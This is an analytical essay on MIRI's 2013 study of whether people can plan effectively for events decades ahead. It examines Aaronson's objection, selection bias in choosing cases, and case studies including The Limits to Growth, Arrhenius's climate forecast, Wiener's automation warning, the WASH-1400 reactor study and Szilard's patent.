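# How effectively can we plan for future decades? The 2013 MIRI study by Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick

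## The question MIRI asked and how it was investigated

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, to make sure that smarter-than-human artificial intelligence turns out well for people. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director in 2013, described it as "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group". MIRI's staff believed that the events they hoped to influence were at least a few decades away. In the summer of 2013, Muehlhauser asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, to study history to find out whether people can do anything useful about events that far ahead. In September, MIRI published a summary of the first findings, *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013).

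MIRI wanted to know to what extent people can act now in ways that will predictably have good effects on AI decades later, and which factors predict success or failure in such planning. It also asked both questions about planning for future decades in general. Researchers can use history to study only the general questions, because there are no past cases of advanced AI.

Sinick did the research and reported by email. Muehlhauser suggested many of the cases, asked Sinick to return to the sources when a verdict looked premature, and wrote the summary. Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) released the emails, which run from 15 June to 14 August, under their subject line, *Can we know what to do about AI?* Muehlhauser continued to work on the subject, writing *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

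### Aaronson's question

The project began as a reply to one critic. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who works mainly on quantum computing, had been arguing with Yudkowsky for years. In his blog post *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia". When a reader asked whether anyone could prepare for such a thing, Aaronson replied that this was exactly the question. He asked how people could know, with so long to go, how to prepare or whether their preparations would do more harm than good. He and Yudkowsky discussed the same question in a video conversation in 2009. MIRI's volunteers later transcribed it, and MIRI published *New Transcript* (2013) on 29 May, seventeen days before the first email to Sinick.

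In that email Muehlhauser quoted Aaronson's challenge: given our ignorance about AI, how on earth should anyone act on the conclusion that AIs might not be friendly to humans? Muehlhauser had just asked Aaronson whether he would still object if he accepted the probabilities for AI's arrival in Muehlhauser's *When will AI be created?* (2013). Aaronson said he would not. If he gave any significant weight to AI within a few decades, he said, his views about the most pressing tasks would almost certainly change.

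Muehlhauser thought he had already answered the point about dates, but he went on to construct a harder objection. He asked how anyone could know so far in advance what to do about AI, even if it is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of this century. Sinick (2013), announcing the project on the forum LessWrong, called this steel-manning, which means constructing the strongest version of an opponent's case before replying to it.

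Muehlhauser told Sinick that this was not exactly Aaronson's objection, but it was probably closer than Muehlhauser thought. In a comment under the 2009 video, *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson had named two conditions that would make Yudkowsky's preoccupation sensible: that such AI is near, and that present actions have "even a fighting chance" of affecting it in predictable ways. His 2013 answer treated the second condition as part of the first, but later events separated them again. In December 2023, Aaronson conceded in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong about timing. He had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, not on those who expected things to stay as they were.

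Aaronson did not concede the other point. In a 2025 comment below his post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he still endorsed his 2008 question: supposing you are right, what exactly do you want me to do about it? He added that one can make a case that Yudkowsky's warnings sped AI up, because the attention they drew played a direct role in founding the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. He found the requests people make today, such as safety regulation, straightforward. This is one critic looking back on his own record, so it proves little about whether early action was hopeless. It does show that someone can give up all doubt about timing and still doubt that early action would help, which is the doubt Muehlhauser set out to test.

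### Proposition P

At the centre of the stronger objection Muehlhauser put a claim he labelled P: that it is "very hard to nudge specific distant events in a positive direction" by measures that people take now and aim narrowly at those events. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of this century. (The objector grants this.)
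2. It is very hard to improve a specific distant event by highly targeted action today. (This is P.)
3. Yudkowsky's mathematical research on "Friendly AI" is a highly targeted action aimed at a specific distant event.
4. So that research is unlikely to improve how AI arrives, and what people can usefully do from this distance is help society handle future crises in general, for instance by improving the institutions that make decisions or by spreading habits of rational thought.

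The mathematical research is a targeted intervention, and the work on institutions is a broad one. Muehlhauser worded step 4, the last step, cautiously, saying that P would "weigh against" the mathematics and "might" weigh in favour of the broad work. He was right to be cautious, because P is a claim about targeted action only, and the second half of the step doesn't follow from it. A reform of how governments make decisions also has to survive for decades before it can help with a crisis decades away, and reforms decay. Getting from P to broad interventions requires a further premise, perhaps that broad work fails less often because it doesn't depend on a detailed picture of the event. That premise is plausible, but Muehlhauser and Sinick drew up their cases to test P, and those cases can't do much to establish the further premise.

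Muehlhauser listed three ways for targeted action to fail: it might have no lasting effect, it might miss its mark, or it might backfire. Each can happen even when the forecast behind the action is right. Suppose a town council correctly predicts in 1980 that the river will flood the lower town within forty years, and builds a wall. The wall may crumble by 2000. The river may change course and flood the town from the other side. Or families may feel safe behind the wall and build there, so that more of them drown when the water comes over the top.

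A long-range forecast is a statement about what will happen ten or more years ahead, and long-range planning means acting now on such a forecast to change the outcome. Anyone can score a forecast by waiting, but scoring a plan requires working out the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. For example, a town's flood wall makes no difference, even if it holds, if the province was going to dam the river upstream anyway. Muehlhauser asked in his first email what sorts of counterfactual history the project could do, and he later assigned Sinick some chapters on the subject by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

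Aaronson's 2023 post may contain a real example of a forecast that was correct overall but wrong in its details. Yudkowsky foresaw powerful AI, but on Aaronson's reading he expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to it, whereas the advances came from making neural networks larger. Research designed around such a key could fail to achieve its purpose even though its author was right that powerful AI was coming.

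P is less worrying than it seems for someone who thinks the stakes are enormous, if the only danger is wasted effort. An action with probability *p* of bringing a benefit *B* is worth roughly *pB* minus its cost, so a large enough *B* makes up for a small *p*. One of the LessWrong readers who answered Sinick illustrated this with asteroid tracking, which cost about $100 million and removed, on a generous estimate, a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. At that price, removing a 9% risk would be worth $9 trillion.

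The action might also backfire. If it has probability *q* of causing a harm *H*, its value is *pB* − *qH* minus the cost, and when the stakes are enormous, *H* is likely to be enormous too. If *p* and *q* are both tiny and nobody can tell which is larger, the size of the stakes is no longer a reason to act. Historical cases would therefore be most valuable for showing how often well-meant early action makes matters worse.

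### Two months of email

Muehlhauser and Sinick brainstormed a list of people who had predicted something ten or more years out and used the prediction to guide their actions. Sinick's July announcement listed eleven entries. The earliest was the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius's 1896 prediction of man-made climate change. Others included the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt to keep his atomic patent from the Germans, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warnings about intelligent machines, the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and China's one-child policy. Two entries were little more than placeholders; one read "Long term computer security research".

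Sinick wanted speculative cases. When a reader suggested mortgages, retirement saving and buildings that take more than ten years to finish, he replied that people making those plans have a clear historical precedent, which advanced AI lacks.

Muehlhauser and Sinick committed in advance to publishing their whole exchange with minor editing, as Sinick had already done with the charity evaluator GiveWell on the subject of insecticide-treated bed nets. A LessWrong reader later pressed Sinick on a judgement about Wiener that Muehlhauser had carried from the emails into the summary. Sinick admitted that it came mainly from a general expectation about how people behave, not from anything specific to Wiener. He said that justifying every statement carefully in so long an exchange would have taken too much time. That is reasonable for working emails, but it is also a good reason to treat the briefer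 verdicts in them as first impressions.

For background they chose two books, Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*, on why predictions fail, and Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, on how well experts forecast. Sinick finished Silver's book by 1 July and sent chapter-by-chapter notes. Many of them concern overfitting, which means matching a model so closely to past data that it captures the noise as well. A simple model of how baseball players' performance changes with age beat a complicated one that divided them into classes. The Gutenberg–Richter law is a basic statistical law for how often earthquakes of each size occur, and attempts to predict more precisely have generally done worse. Averaging several experts' forecasts improves on the average individual's by 15 to 20 percent.

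Weather forecasting, by contrast, made Sinick more optimistic. Meteorologists run their models from many different starting conditions and average the results, and their probabilities are well calibrated, so when they say 30 percent, it rains about 30 percent of the time. Sinick told Muehlhauser that this made him more hopeful about predicting the future "several decades down the road", but added that meteorologists have very good feedback loops. That caveat removes most of the example's support for long-range forecasting. Long-range forecasters can also use averaging and simple models, but they can't correct their methods daily. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was any good, while someone forecasting thirty years ahead might find out once in a career.

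Silver's examples are mostly about forecasting rather than planning, but two of the notes touch on P. Local officials handled Hurricane Katrina badly because they didn't listen to the forecasters early enough. Governments prepare for terrorist attacks, but often for the wrong kinds, and they had never considered the scenario of 11 September.

On 14 August, Sinick dealt with the remaining items in four messages sent within 34 minutes. He had read the Wikipedia article on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, and the article's references. He had not looked into asteroid deflection, long-term computer security or deliberate long-term efforts to produce revolutionary technologies. He had also not read Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, which bears directly on the question because it scores experts' forecasts. MIRI published at this early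 stage to get feedback on whether the project was worth continuing, and warned that it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

### Which cases got onto the list

Readers of Sinick's announcement criticized the list of cases. One wrote that many of the cases are famous precisely because somebody saw far ahead or had a large effect, which makes the share of successes among them "almost meaningless". Another compared lists of successful predictions to choosing ten coin flips that came up heads and then being amazed. Both were describing selection bias, the distortion that arises when the choice of cases depends on how they turned out. Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong, and said that in any case "we're not simply counting successes and failures."

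The emails make the readers' complaint look stronger, because they show that cases were chosen by reputation. Szilard, Arrhenius and the reactor study all came from a paragraph that Muehlhauser and a co-author had drafted for an earlier paper, as examples of people who had "managed to reason usefully and somewhat accurately about the future". They cut the paragraph because they had no time to check the stories. *The Limits to Growth* was included as a prophecy reputed to have failed. On 18 June Muehlhauser asked for cases that seemed more likely, in advance, to have been successes.

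Sinick's reply does defend some of the work. MIRI never published a success rate. A single well-documented success shows that a thing can be done, regardless of how anyone found the case, and studying a failure closely can show how plans go wrong. But P is a claim about how hard something is, which amounts to how often people who try it succeed, and a list of famous cases leaves out most of the people who tried.

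Selective memory also undermines MIRI's question about which factors predict success, because it can create misleading differences between the successes and the failures. The reader who raised the objection was too generous in thinking that such differences could still be interesting. For example, there might be 100 calm forecasters and 100 alarming ones, with half of each group right. If people remember all the alarming forecasters but only the calm ones who were right, a historian relying on the remembered cases will find 50 calm forecasters with a perfect record and 100 alarming ones who were right half the time. The historian will conclude that calm people forecast better, even though calm made no difference in the full population.

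When the summary came out, a commenter on MIRI's post proposed defining a domain first and then studying every long-term prediction in it, for example in the first hundred studies that a database returns for a fixed set of keywords. This is the right design for forecasts because it includes the forgotten failures. It would help less with plans, because people who act on a forecast and achieve nothing seldom write a study about it. Even with a complete list of predictions, researchers would still have to work out the counterfactuals one at a time.

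Another commenter pointed out that people sometimes heed a warning and avoid the danger, which makes the warning look mistaken, and that these may be the cases MIRI had most reason to care about. Silver makes a similar point about disease outbreaks. A reader on the LessWrong thread had already suggested the Year 2000 computer bug as an example. When Sinick asked how large the threat had really been, the reader could offer only competing cost estimates and a personal preference for fixing things when they fail.

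## Three cases studied closely: The Limits to Growth, Arrhenius and Wiener

MIRI drew lessons from only three of its cases: *The Limits to Growth*, Svante Arrhenius's forecast of a warmer climate, and Norbert Wiener's warning about automation. Sinick reversed his opinion of *The Limits to Growth* after reading it, so that case also tests how far to trust the study's quicker judgements.

### A verdict reversed

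The Club of Rome, an informal network of scientists, officials and industrialists, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The team used a computer model of the world, later known as World3, to trace how population, food, industry, pollution and nonrenewable resources affect one another. They concluded that if the growth trends of the time continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years. The most probable result would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity.

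This is a conditional forecast, a claim about what follows if a trend continues, not a claim that it will continue. A doctor who tells a heavy drinker that he will be dead in ten years unless he stops has made no mistake if the man stops and lives. The doctor would be wrong only if the man kept drinking and was still alive ten years later.

Sinick at first dismissed the book without reading it. In emails that he and Muehlhauser published, he wrote on 17 June that the team seemed to have no strong record. He also thought they had missed the obvious point, made by the economist Julian Simon in 1980, that people substitute another resource when one runs short. Five days later he added that Donella Meadows had been about 31 at the time, Dennis Meadows about 30 and Jørgen Randers about 27, and that two of the four authors had not finished their doctorates. He called the investigation complete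 and counted the authors' youth as evidence against MIRI, whose own staff were young and inexperienced.

Muehlhauser replied the same afternoon that Sinick had not yet found out whether the analysis was wrong. The authors might have overlooked substitution, or they might have had reasons to think it wouldn't matter. Until Sinick knew, he and Muehlhauser had only "a priori guesses about the relevance of age and prestige". Sinick glanced at a synopsis of the 2004 sequel, found its support for the authors' views very weak, and put the subject aside. Then he read most of the original, and on 7 July he reported that critics and advocates had both misrepresented it. He wrote that the authors qualified their claims carefully and that the book "doesn't look naive even in retrospect".

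### The argument about pollution

*The Limits to Growth* begins its answer on substitution in chapter 2, with chromium, though Sinick found the answer in chapter 4. At the 1970 rate of use, known chromium reserves would last *s* = 420 years. If use grows by a fraction *r* each year, they last only ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years. With *r* = 0.026, that is 95 years, or 154 years with five times as much ore. Meadows and colleagues then ran a fuller model in which rising prices push buyers towards other metals. In this model, mining stops after 125 years, by which time substitutes have replaced chromium in 60 percent of its original uses.

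In chapter 4 they grant the optimists their resources and look for what would end growth instead. They add one improvement after another, most of them starting in 1975:

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| No major change (the "standard run") | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new materials to a quarter | Pollution |
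| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| The same, with crop yields doubled | Pollution |
| The same, with perfect voluntary birth control | Food, resources and pollution together |

Growth ends before 2100 in every model run in The Limits to Growth. Pollution returns even after a fourfold cut in pollution per unit of industrial output, because two doublings of output cancel the cut. Deeper cuts are expensive. At one beet-sugar plant, removing organic waste cost less than $1 a pound for the first 30 percent and $60 a pound at 95 percent. Pollutants also take years to do visible harm, so industry can grow well past the safe level before anyone notices.

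The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that each improvement happens once and then stops. When Sinick described the model in June as exponential demand against linear supply, Muehlhauser made the general point that what matters is which of the two grows faster. If pollution per unit of output fell as quickly as output rose, total pollution would never increase. Meadows and colleagues could answer that the sugar plant's costs show why such progress can't last. But nobody knew in 1972 how those costs would change over a century, and the model can't show that progress will stop when its builders assumed it would.

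### Three statements checked against the book

Sinick gave the core claim as a likely collapse "by 2100". That is fair, if slightly loose. A hundred years from 1972 is 2072, but the authors ran the model to 2100 and called the exact timing "not meaningful". He was less accurate in saying that they make very few strong claims, if any. They wrote that, assuming no major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", which is a strong claim even though it is conditional.

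MIRI's summary adds that the book makes no significant predictions that turned out to be wrong. The Limits to Growth did repeat some bad projections: 7 billion people by 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and more than 900,000 megawatts of American nuclear capacity, roughly nine times what the country had. The book's argument doesn't depend on either number. The best-known criticism of the book, that it predicted resources would run out by 1990, is false. This misreading probably comes from its table of known reserves, where oil lasts 20 years and gold 9 if consumption keeps growing. The book presents this as arithmetic and says that real availability would depend on much more.

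Sinick's third statement was that *The Limits to Growth* makes no policy recommendations. The book does recommend a goal, deliberate checks on the growth of population and capital, but it leaves the means open. It says that "the general direction for action is obvious" and admits that it can say "very little" about practical steps. It also urges haste, because in one model run, policies that produce a lasting balance if they begin in 1975 fail to do so if they begin in 2000.

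Muehlhauser had originally asked whether anyone carried out the recommendations in *The Limits to Growth*, and with what effect. Sinick promised to spend a little time on that question, but the emails contain only a magazine passage about the book's more hysterical admirers. He had established that the book's forecasts were careful but learned nothing about whether anyone can plan on such forecasts.

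### Half a century of data

The Australian researcher Graham Turner compared the book's scenarios with world data in 2008, 2012 and 2014. He found that the data had followed the standard run far more closely than the scenario of rapid technical progress or the "stabilized world" scenario, in which people also choose to limit growth. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with the 2004 version of the model and ten variables, and added the scenario with doubled resources. Herrington counted a scenario as matching a variable if it was within 20 percent of the latest observed value and within 50 percent of its rate of change, and if its typical error over the whole period was no more than 20 percent.

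This time the doubled-resources and technology scenarios fitted best, rather than the standard run, and the stabilized world fitted worst. By about 1990 it was clear that fossil fuels were more plentiful than *The Limits to Growth* had assumed for the standard run, which is a point in Simon's favour. Pollution causes a collapse in the doubled-resources scenario, while the technology scenario has only a moderate decline. Herrington could not tell which of the two the world was following, because for several variables they diverge only after 2020.

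Even so, in an article on the Club of Rome's website, *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Herrington could name no other model that had forecast so accurately several decades ahead. That gives the model's agreement with the data too much weight, because its scenarios mostly made the same predictions until about 2020. Data favour one scenario over another only to the extent that the scenarios' predictions differ.

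Sinick's friend Vipul Naik had pointed out to him in 2013 that people design models to do well in the near term, so early success is weak evidence for bolder claims about later periods. Sinick therefore called the significance of Turner's result unclear in his *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material* (2013). The result also needs to be compared with a baseline, a simple rival method. Extending the trends of 1972 in a straight line would also have forecast more people, more industry and more pollution by 2020. World3 earns credit by forecasting better than this baseline, and its best chance to do so is at the turning point.

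In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data better. Their version still predicts overshoot and collapse in the coming decade, but most peaks are higher and come a few years later. Because they tuned the model to past data, its fit to those data doesn't test it. Postponing a predicted collapse as its date approaches is somewhat suspicious, though a few years is a small delay for a fifty-year forecast. The forecast will have failed if food and industrial output per person keep rising well into the 2040s and people have not chosen to limit growth.

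Critics have mostly attacked the model's structure. The economist Robert Solow argued in 1973 that scarcity would raise prices and that pollution would bring regulation and higher taxes. Herrington answers that taxes still don't cover the social cost of pollution, and that subsidies for fossil fuels amount to 6.4 percent of world output. This is a good reply to the claim that correction is automatic, but it doesn't show that correction will come too late. Other critics found that small changes in the parameters could considerably change a scenario's path. Turner reran their versions and confirmed this sensitivity, but the model still overshot and collapsed.

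Vaclav Smil, who writes on energy and the environment, thought the variables made little sense. World3 has one quantity for all nonrenewable resources and another for all persistent pollution, so it doesn't distinguish oil, which people can replace, from phosphate rock, which they can't. I think no comparison of curves can answer this objection, because we can learn little about a made-up total or its proxy from a match between them.

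### Arrhenius gets the physics and misses the consequences

Arrhenius published his calculation in 1896, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature of the Ground*. He found that when carbon dioxide grows by equal multiples, temperature rises by nearly equal steps. In modern notation:

warming = S × log₂(C/C₀)

Here C₀ is the starting concentration, C is the new one, and S is the warming from each doubling. Arrhenius put S at 5 to 6 °C, and a central modern estimate is 3 °C. Carbon dioxide has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to about 425, and log₂(425/280) is 0.60. The formula therefore gives 3.3 °C of warming with S = 5.5 and 1.8 °C with S = 3. Both figures are for equilibrium, after the oceans have finished warming.

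MIRI's summary credits Arrhenius with the same equation scientists use today. His equation had the right form, but his value of S was nearly twice as large as it should have been. The early draft by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, from which this case came, claimed that he predicted the warming from a doubling "within 2°C". Measured against 3 °C, his estimate was 2 to 3 °C too high, so only the bottom of his range meets that standard. His later figure of 4 °C, in *Worlds in the Making* (1908), meets it easily. The standard is lenient, since a guess of 1 °C would also meet it.

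Sinick thought Arrhenius had mostly ignored how extra carbon dioxide would affect other influences on temperature, but Arrhenius did account for the most important of them, the additional water vapour that warmer air holds.

Arrhenius made larger errors about human emissions. In the 1896 paper he cited an estimate that the world burned about 500 million tons of coal a year, enough to raise the carbon dioxide in the air by a thousandth. He later reckoned that the sea absorbs five-sixths of the carbon dioxide people emit. At those rates a 50 percent rise would take 3,000 years. The actual rise since 1896 is more than 40 percent. By 1908 he had seen coal use climb to about 900 million tons a year, and he wrote that industry might change the air noticeably within a few centuries. MIRI's summary is right that he badly underestimated the pace, but it leaves out this later correction.

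Arrhenius also expected the warming to do good. In *Worlds in the Making* he looked forward to "ages with more equable and better climates", especially in the colder regions, and to larger harvests. Sinick observed that if people had believed Arrhenius and burned more coal for the sake of humanity, they would have done harm. Sinick concluded that the case counts against the usefulness of predicting the far future.

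That is too broad. Nobody burned coal on Arrhenius's advice, so this backfire is imagined and isn't evidence of how often real ones happen. It does show where a plan based on his forecast would have failed. Arrhenius calculated the temperatures in long tables, latitude by latitude, but the plan would have depended on his view of the effect on human welfare, which he covered in a few hopeful sentences. Sinick meant to study the case in depth, but the emails contain nothing further on it, and MIRI's account follows what he called his "surface impressions".

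### Wiener's warning to the unions

Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He predicted a second industrial revolution that would devalue the human brain as the first had devalued the arm. Once it was complete, the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". He expected unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke".

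He acted on this on 13 August 1949, when he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. The letter is now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*. A large company had asked Wiener for advice on automatic controls. He described to Reuther the machine he would have recommended, a cheap, fast computer that reads photoelectric cells and thermometers, moves shafts, and checks its own movements. He said it would lead to "the factory without employees". Wiener had turned the company down, but he knew that others would soon have the same idea. So he offered to support the union whether it chose to help produce such machines and keep the profits for labour or to suppress them altogether.

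This is a targeted intervention in the sense of Muehlhauser's proposition P, with a named recipient and a definite proposal. Reuther responded better than earlier union leaders had, but no coordinated plan came of it. Sinick's *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (2013) mainly objects that Wiener ignored how markets adjust. It borrows an example from Yudkowsky in which a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units make ten of each. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog, some workers move to buns, everyone still has a job, and the same 30 units make fifteen of each.

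Sinick also called Wiener a "hedgehog". Isaiah Berlin took the term from an old saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Tetlock used it for experts who explain events through one large idea. He found that foxes, who combine several ideas and change their minds more readily, forecast better. Sinick thought that Wiener's case supported this finding, but the reasoning is close to circular, because he classed Wiener as a hedgehog largely on the basis of the argument that he believed had failed.

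Wei Dai, the LessWrong reader who had pressed Sinick about Wiener, raised three objections. He could not find where Wiener gave a date. He read the prediction as conditional on machines that can do any job a person of average ability can do, for less than that person needs to live on. If such machines existed, there would be no other work, such as making buns, for the displaced workers. He also saw no evidence that Wiener had failed to update. Wiener wrote on the subject from 1947 and died in 1964, and Wei Dai asked what Wiener could have learned in that time that should have changed his mind. Wiener's 1960 article on the social consequences of automation no longer mentioned unemployment.

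Wiener's letter to Reuther answers the objection about dates. He guessed that a critical situation was bound to arise "under any condition in some ten to twenty years", or within two years if a war made it urgent to replace mobilized workers. The Korean War began ten months later, although it took far fewer people from their jobs than the Second World War had. American unemployment was about 3 percent in 1952 and 3.5 percent in 1969. More than a million factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, which began in the 1960s, but nothing like the depression Wiener predicted followed.

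The letter also weakens the conditional reading, at least for 1949, because Wiener thought the machines he already knew how to design would be enough. Wei Dai's reading fits the 1960 article better. Sinick came to agree that Wiener was by then thinking of general machine intelligence, and no longer stood firmly by the remark about updating.

He maintained that Wiener's example still shouldn't count as evidence that predicting AI is impossible, because either Wiener was wrong due to a poor method or he wasn't wrong at all. That argument is sound. But the claim about hedgehogs and MIRI's claim that better habits of thought would have improved Wiener's predictions do not hold up, because both require him to have been wrong. The 1949 letter does contain an error, but Sinick didn't use it, and one man's missed date is weak evidence for a theory of forecasting.

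## The cases set aside, and MIRI's later strategy

Muehlhauser and Sinick spent far less time on most of their other cases. On 22 June 2013, Sinick sent two verdicts 37 minutes apart, one on a reactor safety study and one on Leo Szilard's secret patent. Muehlhauser agreed that afternoon that neither case needed more research. Historians have since written a good deal about the safety study, and MIRI later published 72 pages on the patent.

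### The reactor safety study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it would do. His team drew fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back through the failures of pumps, valves and power supplies that could cause it. If a meltdown requires two independent failures, each with a chance of one in a hundred, the chance of both is one in ten thousand. Adding up the chances for all such chains gives an estimate for the whole plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as the safety regulator, published the final report in 1975. The *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, estimated about one core damage accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

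In an early draft, Muehlhauser and Salamon credited Rasmussen with predicting details of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident that earlier experts had missed. Sinick was unimpressed because the accident came so soon. American power reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years by then. If accidents occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one in *n* reactor-years is 1 − e^(−λn), which is 2 percent for λ = 1/20,000 and *n* = 400. Sinick used 500 reactor-years, which gives 2.5 percent.

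Either the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low. Sinick thought the Chernobyl accident a few years later would be strong evidence against bad luck if it had the same cause. Readers of his post *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* told him the cause was different, because the Soviet reactor had no containment building and its operators were running an experiment. He also noted that Rasmussen's team, which worked from two plants, had not analysed a reactor of the Three Mile Island type. This only weakly excuses the estimate, since the NRC presented the study as an assessment of American commercial plants in general.

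The 2 percent chance of an accident by 1979 that Rasmussen's figure implies looks better beside what regulators had previously believed. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how they had long put the chance of a meltdown at one in a million a year, which implies a 0.04 percent chance by 1979, a fiftieth of Rasmussen's. A contractor had come closer in 1965, with an upper limit of one major accident in 500 years of operation, or up to a 55 percent chance in 400 reactor-years. The Atomic Energy Commission had commissioned that estimate for a study it withheld until 1973, when a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue for it. The comparison is rough, because Three Mile Island wrecked its core but released little radiation.

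Sinick reported that WASH-1400 was "considered to be obsolete", apart from its pioneering use of probabilistic risk assessment. That would have been a fair account of its reputation in early 1979. Critics had attacked its data and calculations, and the NRC had just announced that nobody should use its absolute risk figures uncritically, in a statement reproduced in *Reports Summary Wash 1400*. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It destroyed a reactor, "but it saved a report", as the NRC's historian Wellock (2011) wrote in *The Reactor Safety Study*. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found more danger in small leaks of coolant and in human error. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Probabilistic risk assessment is now part of ordinary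 regulation, and the NRC credits WASH-1400 with the first full-scope use of the method.

Sinick was therefore right about the study's numbers but wrong about its ranking of dangers. He had suspected that admirers could pick a lucky prediction out of its 21 volumes, such as a passage on tidal waves that seemed to anticipate the Fukushima disaster. That suspicion is reasonable for tidal waves, but not for small leaks and human error, which were among the study's main findings.

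The vindication was incomplete, though. Resources' *A Note on the Rasmussen Report* notes that the team seems not to have considered parts of the accident at all, especially the hydrogen bubble that formed in the reactor. The American Nuclear Society's *Correcting History Can Be an Uphill Battle* quotes a letter in which Wellock says that none of the five major investigations called operator error "the" root cause. The operators erred, but the industry understood small leaks poorly and had failed to pass on news of earlier incidents.

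Sinick called the case irrelevant partly because the study made a huge number of small predictions instead of a few salient ones. That is an odd complaint, because many predictions test a method better than a few do. A stronger reason is that the accident happened less than four years after the final report, so the case is evidence about forecasting rare events rather than distant ones.

### Szilard's secret patent

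Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, applied in 1934 for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction. The War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. Sinick did not count this as a "nontrivial future prediction". He argued that anything that releases a huge amount of concentrated energy can serve as a weapon, and that a Jewish refugee needed no foresight to want to keep such a thing from the Nazis. He would have been more impressed if Szilard had filed in secret while a Nazi regime was still years away.

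This argument takes the chain reaction for granted. The following spring, MIRI researcher Katja Grace asked Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, what Szilard had known. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he answered that nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938, so the patent rested on the idea that a chain reaction would follow if one neutron could set off some process that released more than one. Szilard had no such process. He wanted to start looking with iridium, which is fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table, and no experiment supported him. Wellerstein called him "half-crank and half-visionary". The step from chain reaction to bomb was as obvious as Sinick said, but the chain reaction itself was speculative.

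Szilard's case is a weaker example of success than Muehlhauser judged it to be in his draft. Wellerstein doubted that Szilard expected a patent to stop the Germans, and thought he wanted to interest British officials in funding research. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Grace's full study of Szilard, leaves his purpose open and concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

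Szilard did better in 1939, when he asked physicists not to publish results that pointed to a chain reaction. Americans, Britons and Danes agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused and published a count of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the accepted number is about 2.5). According to MIRI, that paper caused several powers to begin weapons programmes. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

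She was also sceptical about the letter that Szilard and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. It led to the creation of a committee, but the committee does not seem to be why the American programme later sped up. Wellerstein attributed the faster pace to a British report of 1941, and doubted that the bomb would have arrived any later without the letter.

MIRI also set aside a wider class of cases, in which scientists hid discoveries for fear of military use, because concealment now rarely delays progress for long. Sinick allowed that John Napier and Robert Boyle might have delayed weapons by thirty years or more, at a time when few people did science, but in a crowded field somebody else soon finds the same thing. The events of 1939 support him, since one refusal to withhold results was enough to end the secrecy. But his argument concerns long delays. In a race between countries,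 a few months' delay can decide who finishes first, so hiding a result might still change the outcome.

Szilard's campaign also had a lasting effect that nobody planned. Voluntary silence turned into security review by the physics journals, then into government secrecy, run first by civilians and later by the army. Wellerstein said that the people who built these arrangements expected them to be temporary, but that much of the secrecy became permanent.

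*Examples of early action on risks* (2016), by AI Impacts, a research project that continued Grace's work, rates the patent "a reasonably good example" of early action, which had to begin at least fifteen years before the expected danger. Szilard may well have thought nuclear weapons were that far off, although the first bomb came only eleven years later. The patent is an example of an attempt rather than a success. Wellerstein thinks it was useful mainly because it kept Szilard interested, so that when he heard about fission he saw at once what it might mean. That is a real benefit of starting early, but it came from five years of thinking about the problem, not from the secrecy.

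### Effects that nobody could trace

Sinick gave up on other cases because he couldn't tell what effect the actions had had. Muehlhauser had suggested looking at Cold War efforts meant to help win the war decades later, such as mathematics education for Russian children. Sinick found it too hard to connect such efforts to the war's outcome, and guessed that much of their benefit was unrelated to it. The Soviet Union's collapse doesn't show whether the education helped, because without it the country might have collapsed sooner, or might have spent the money on something that helped it survive.

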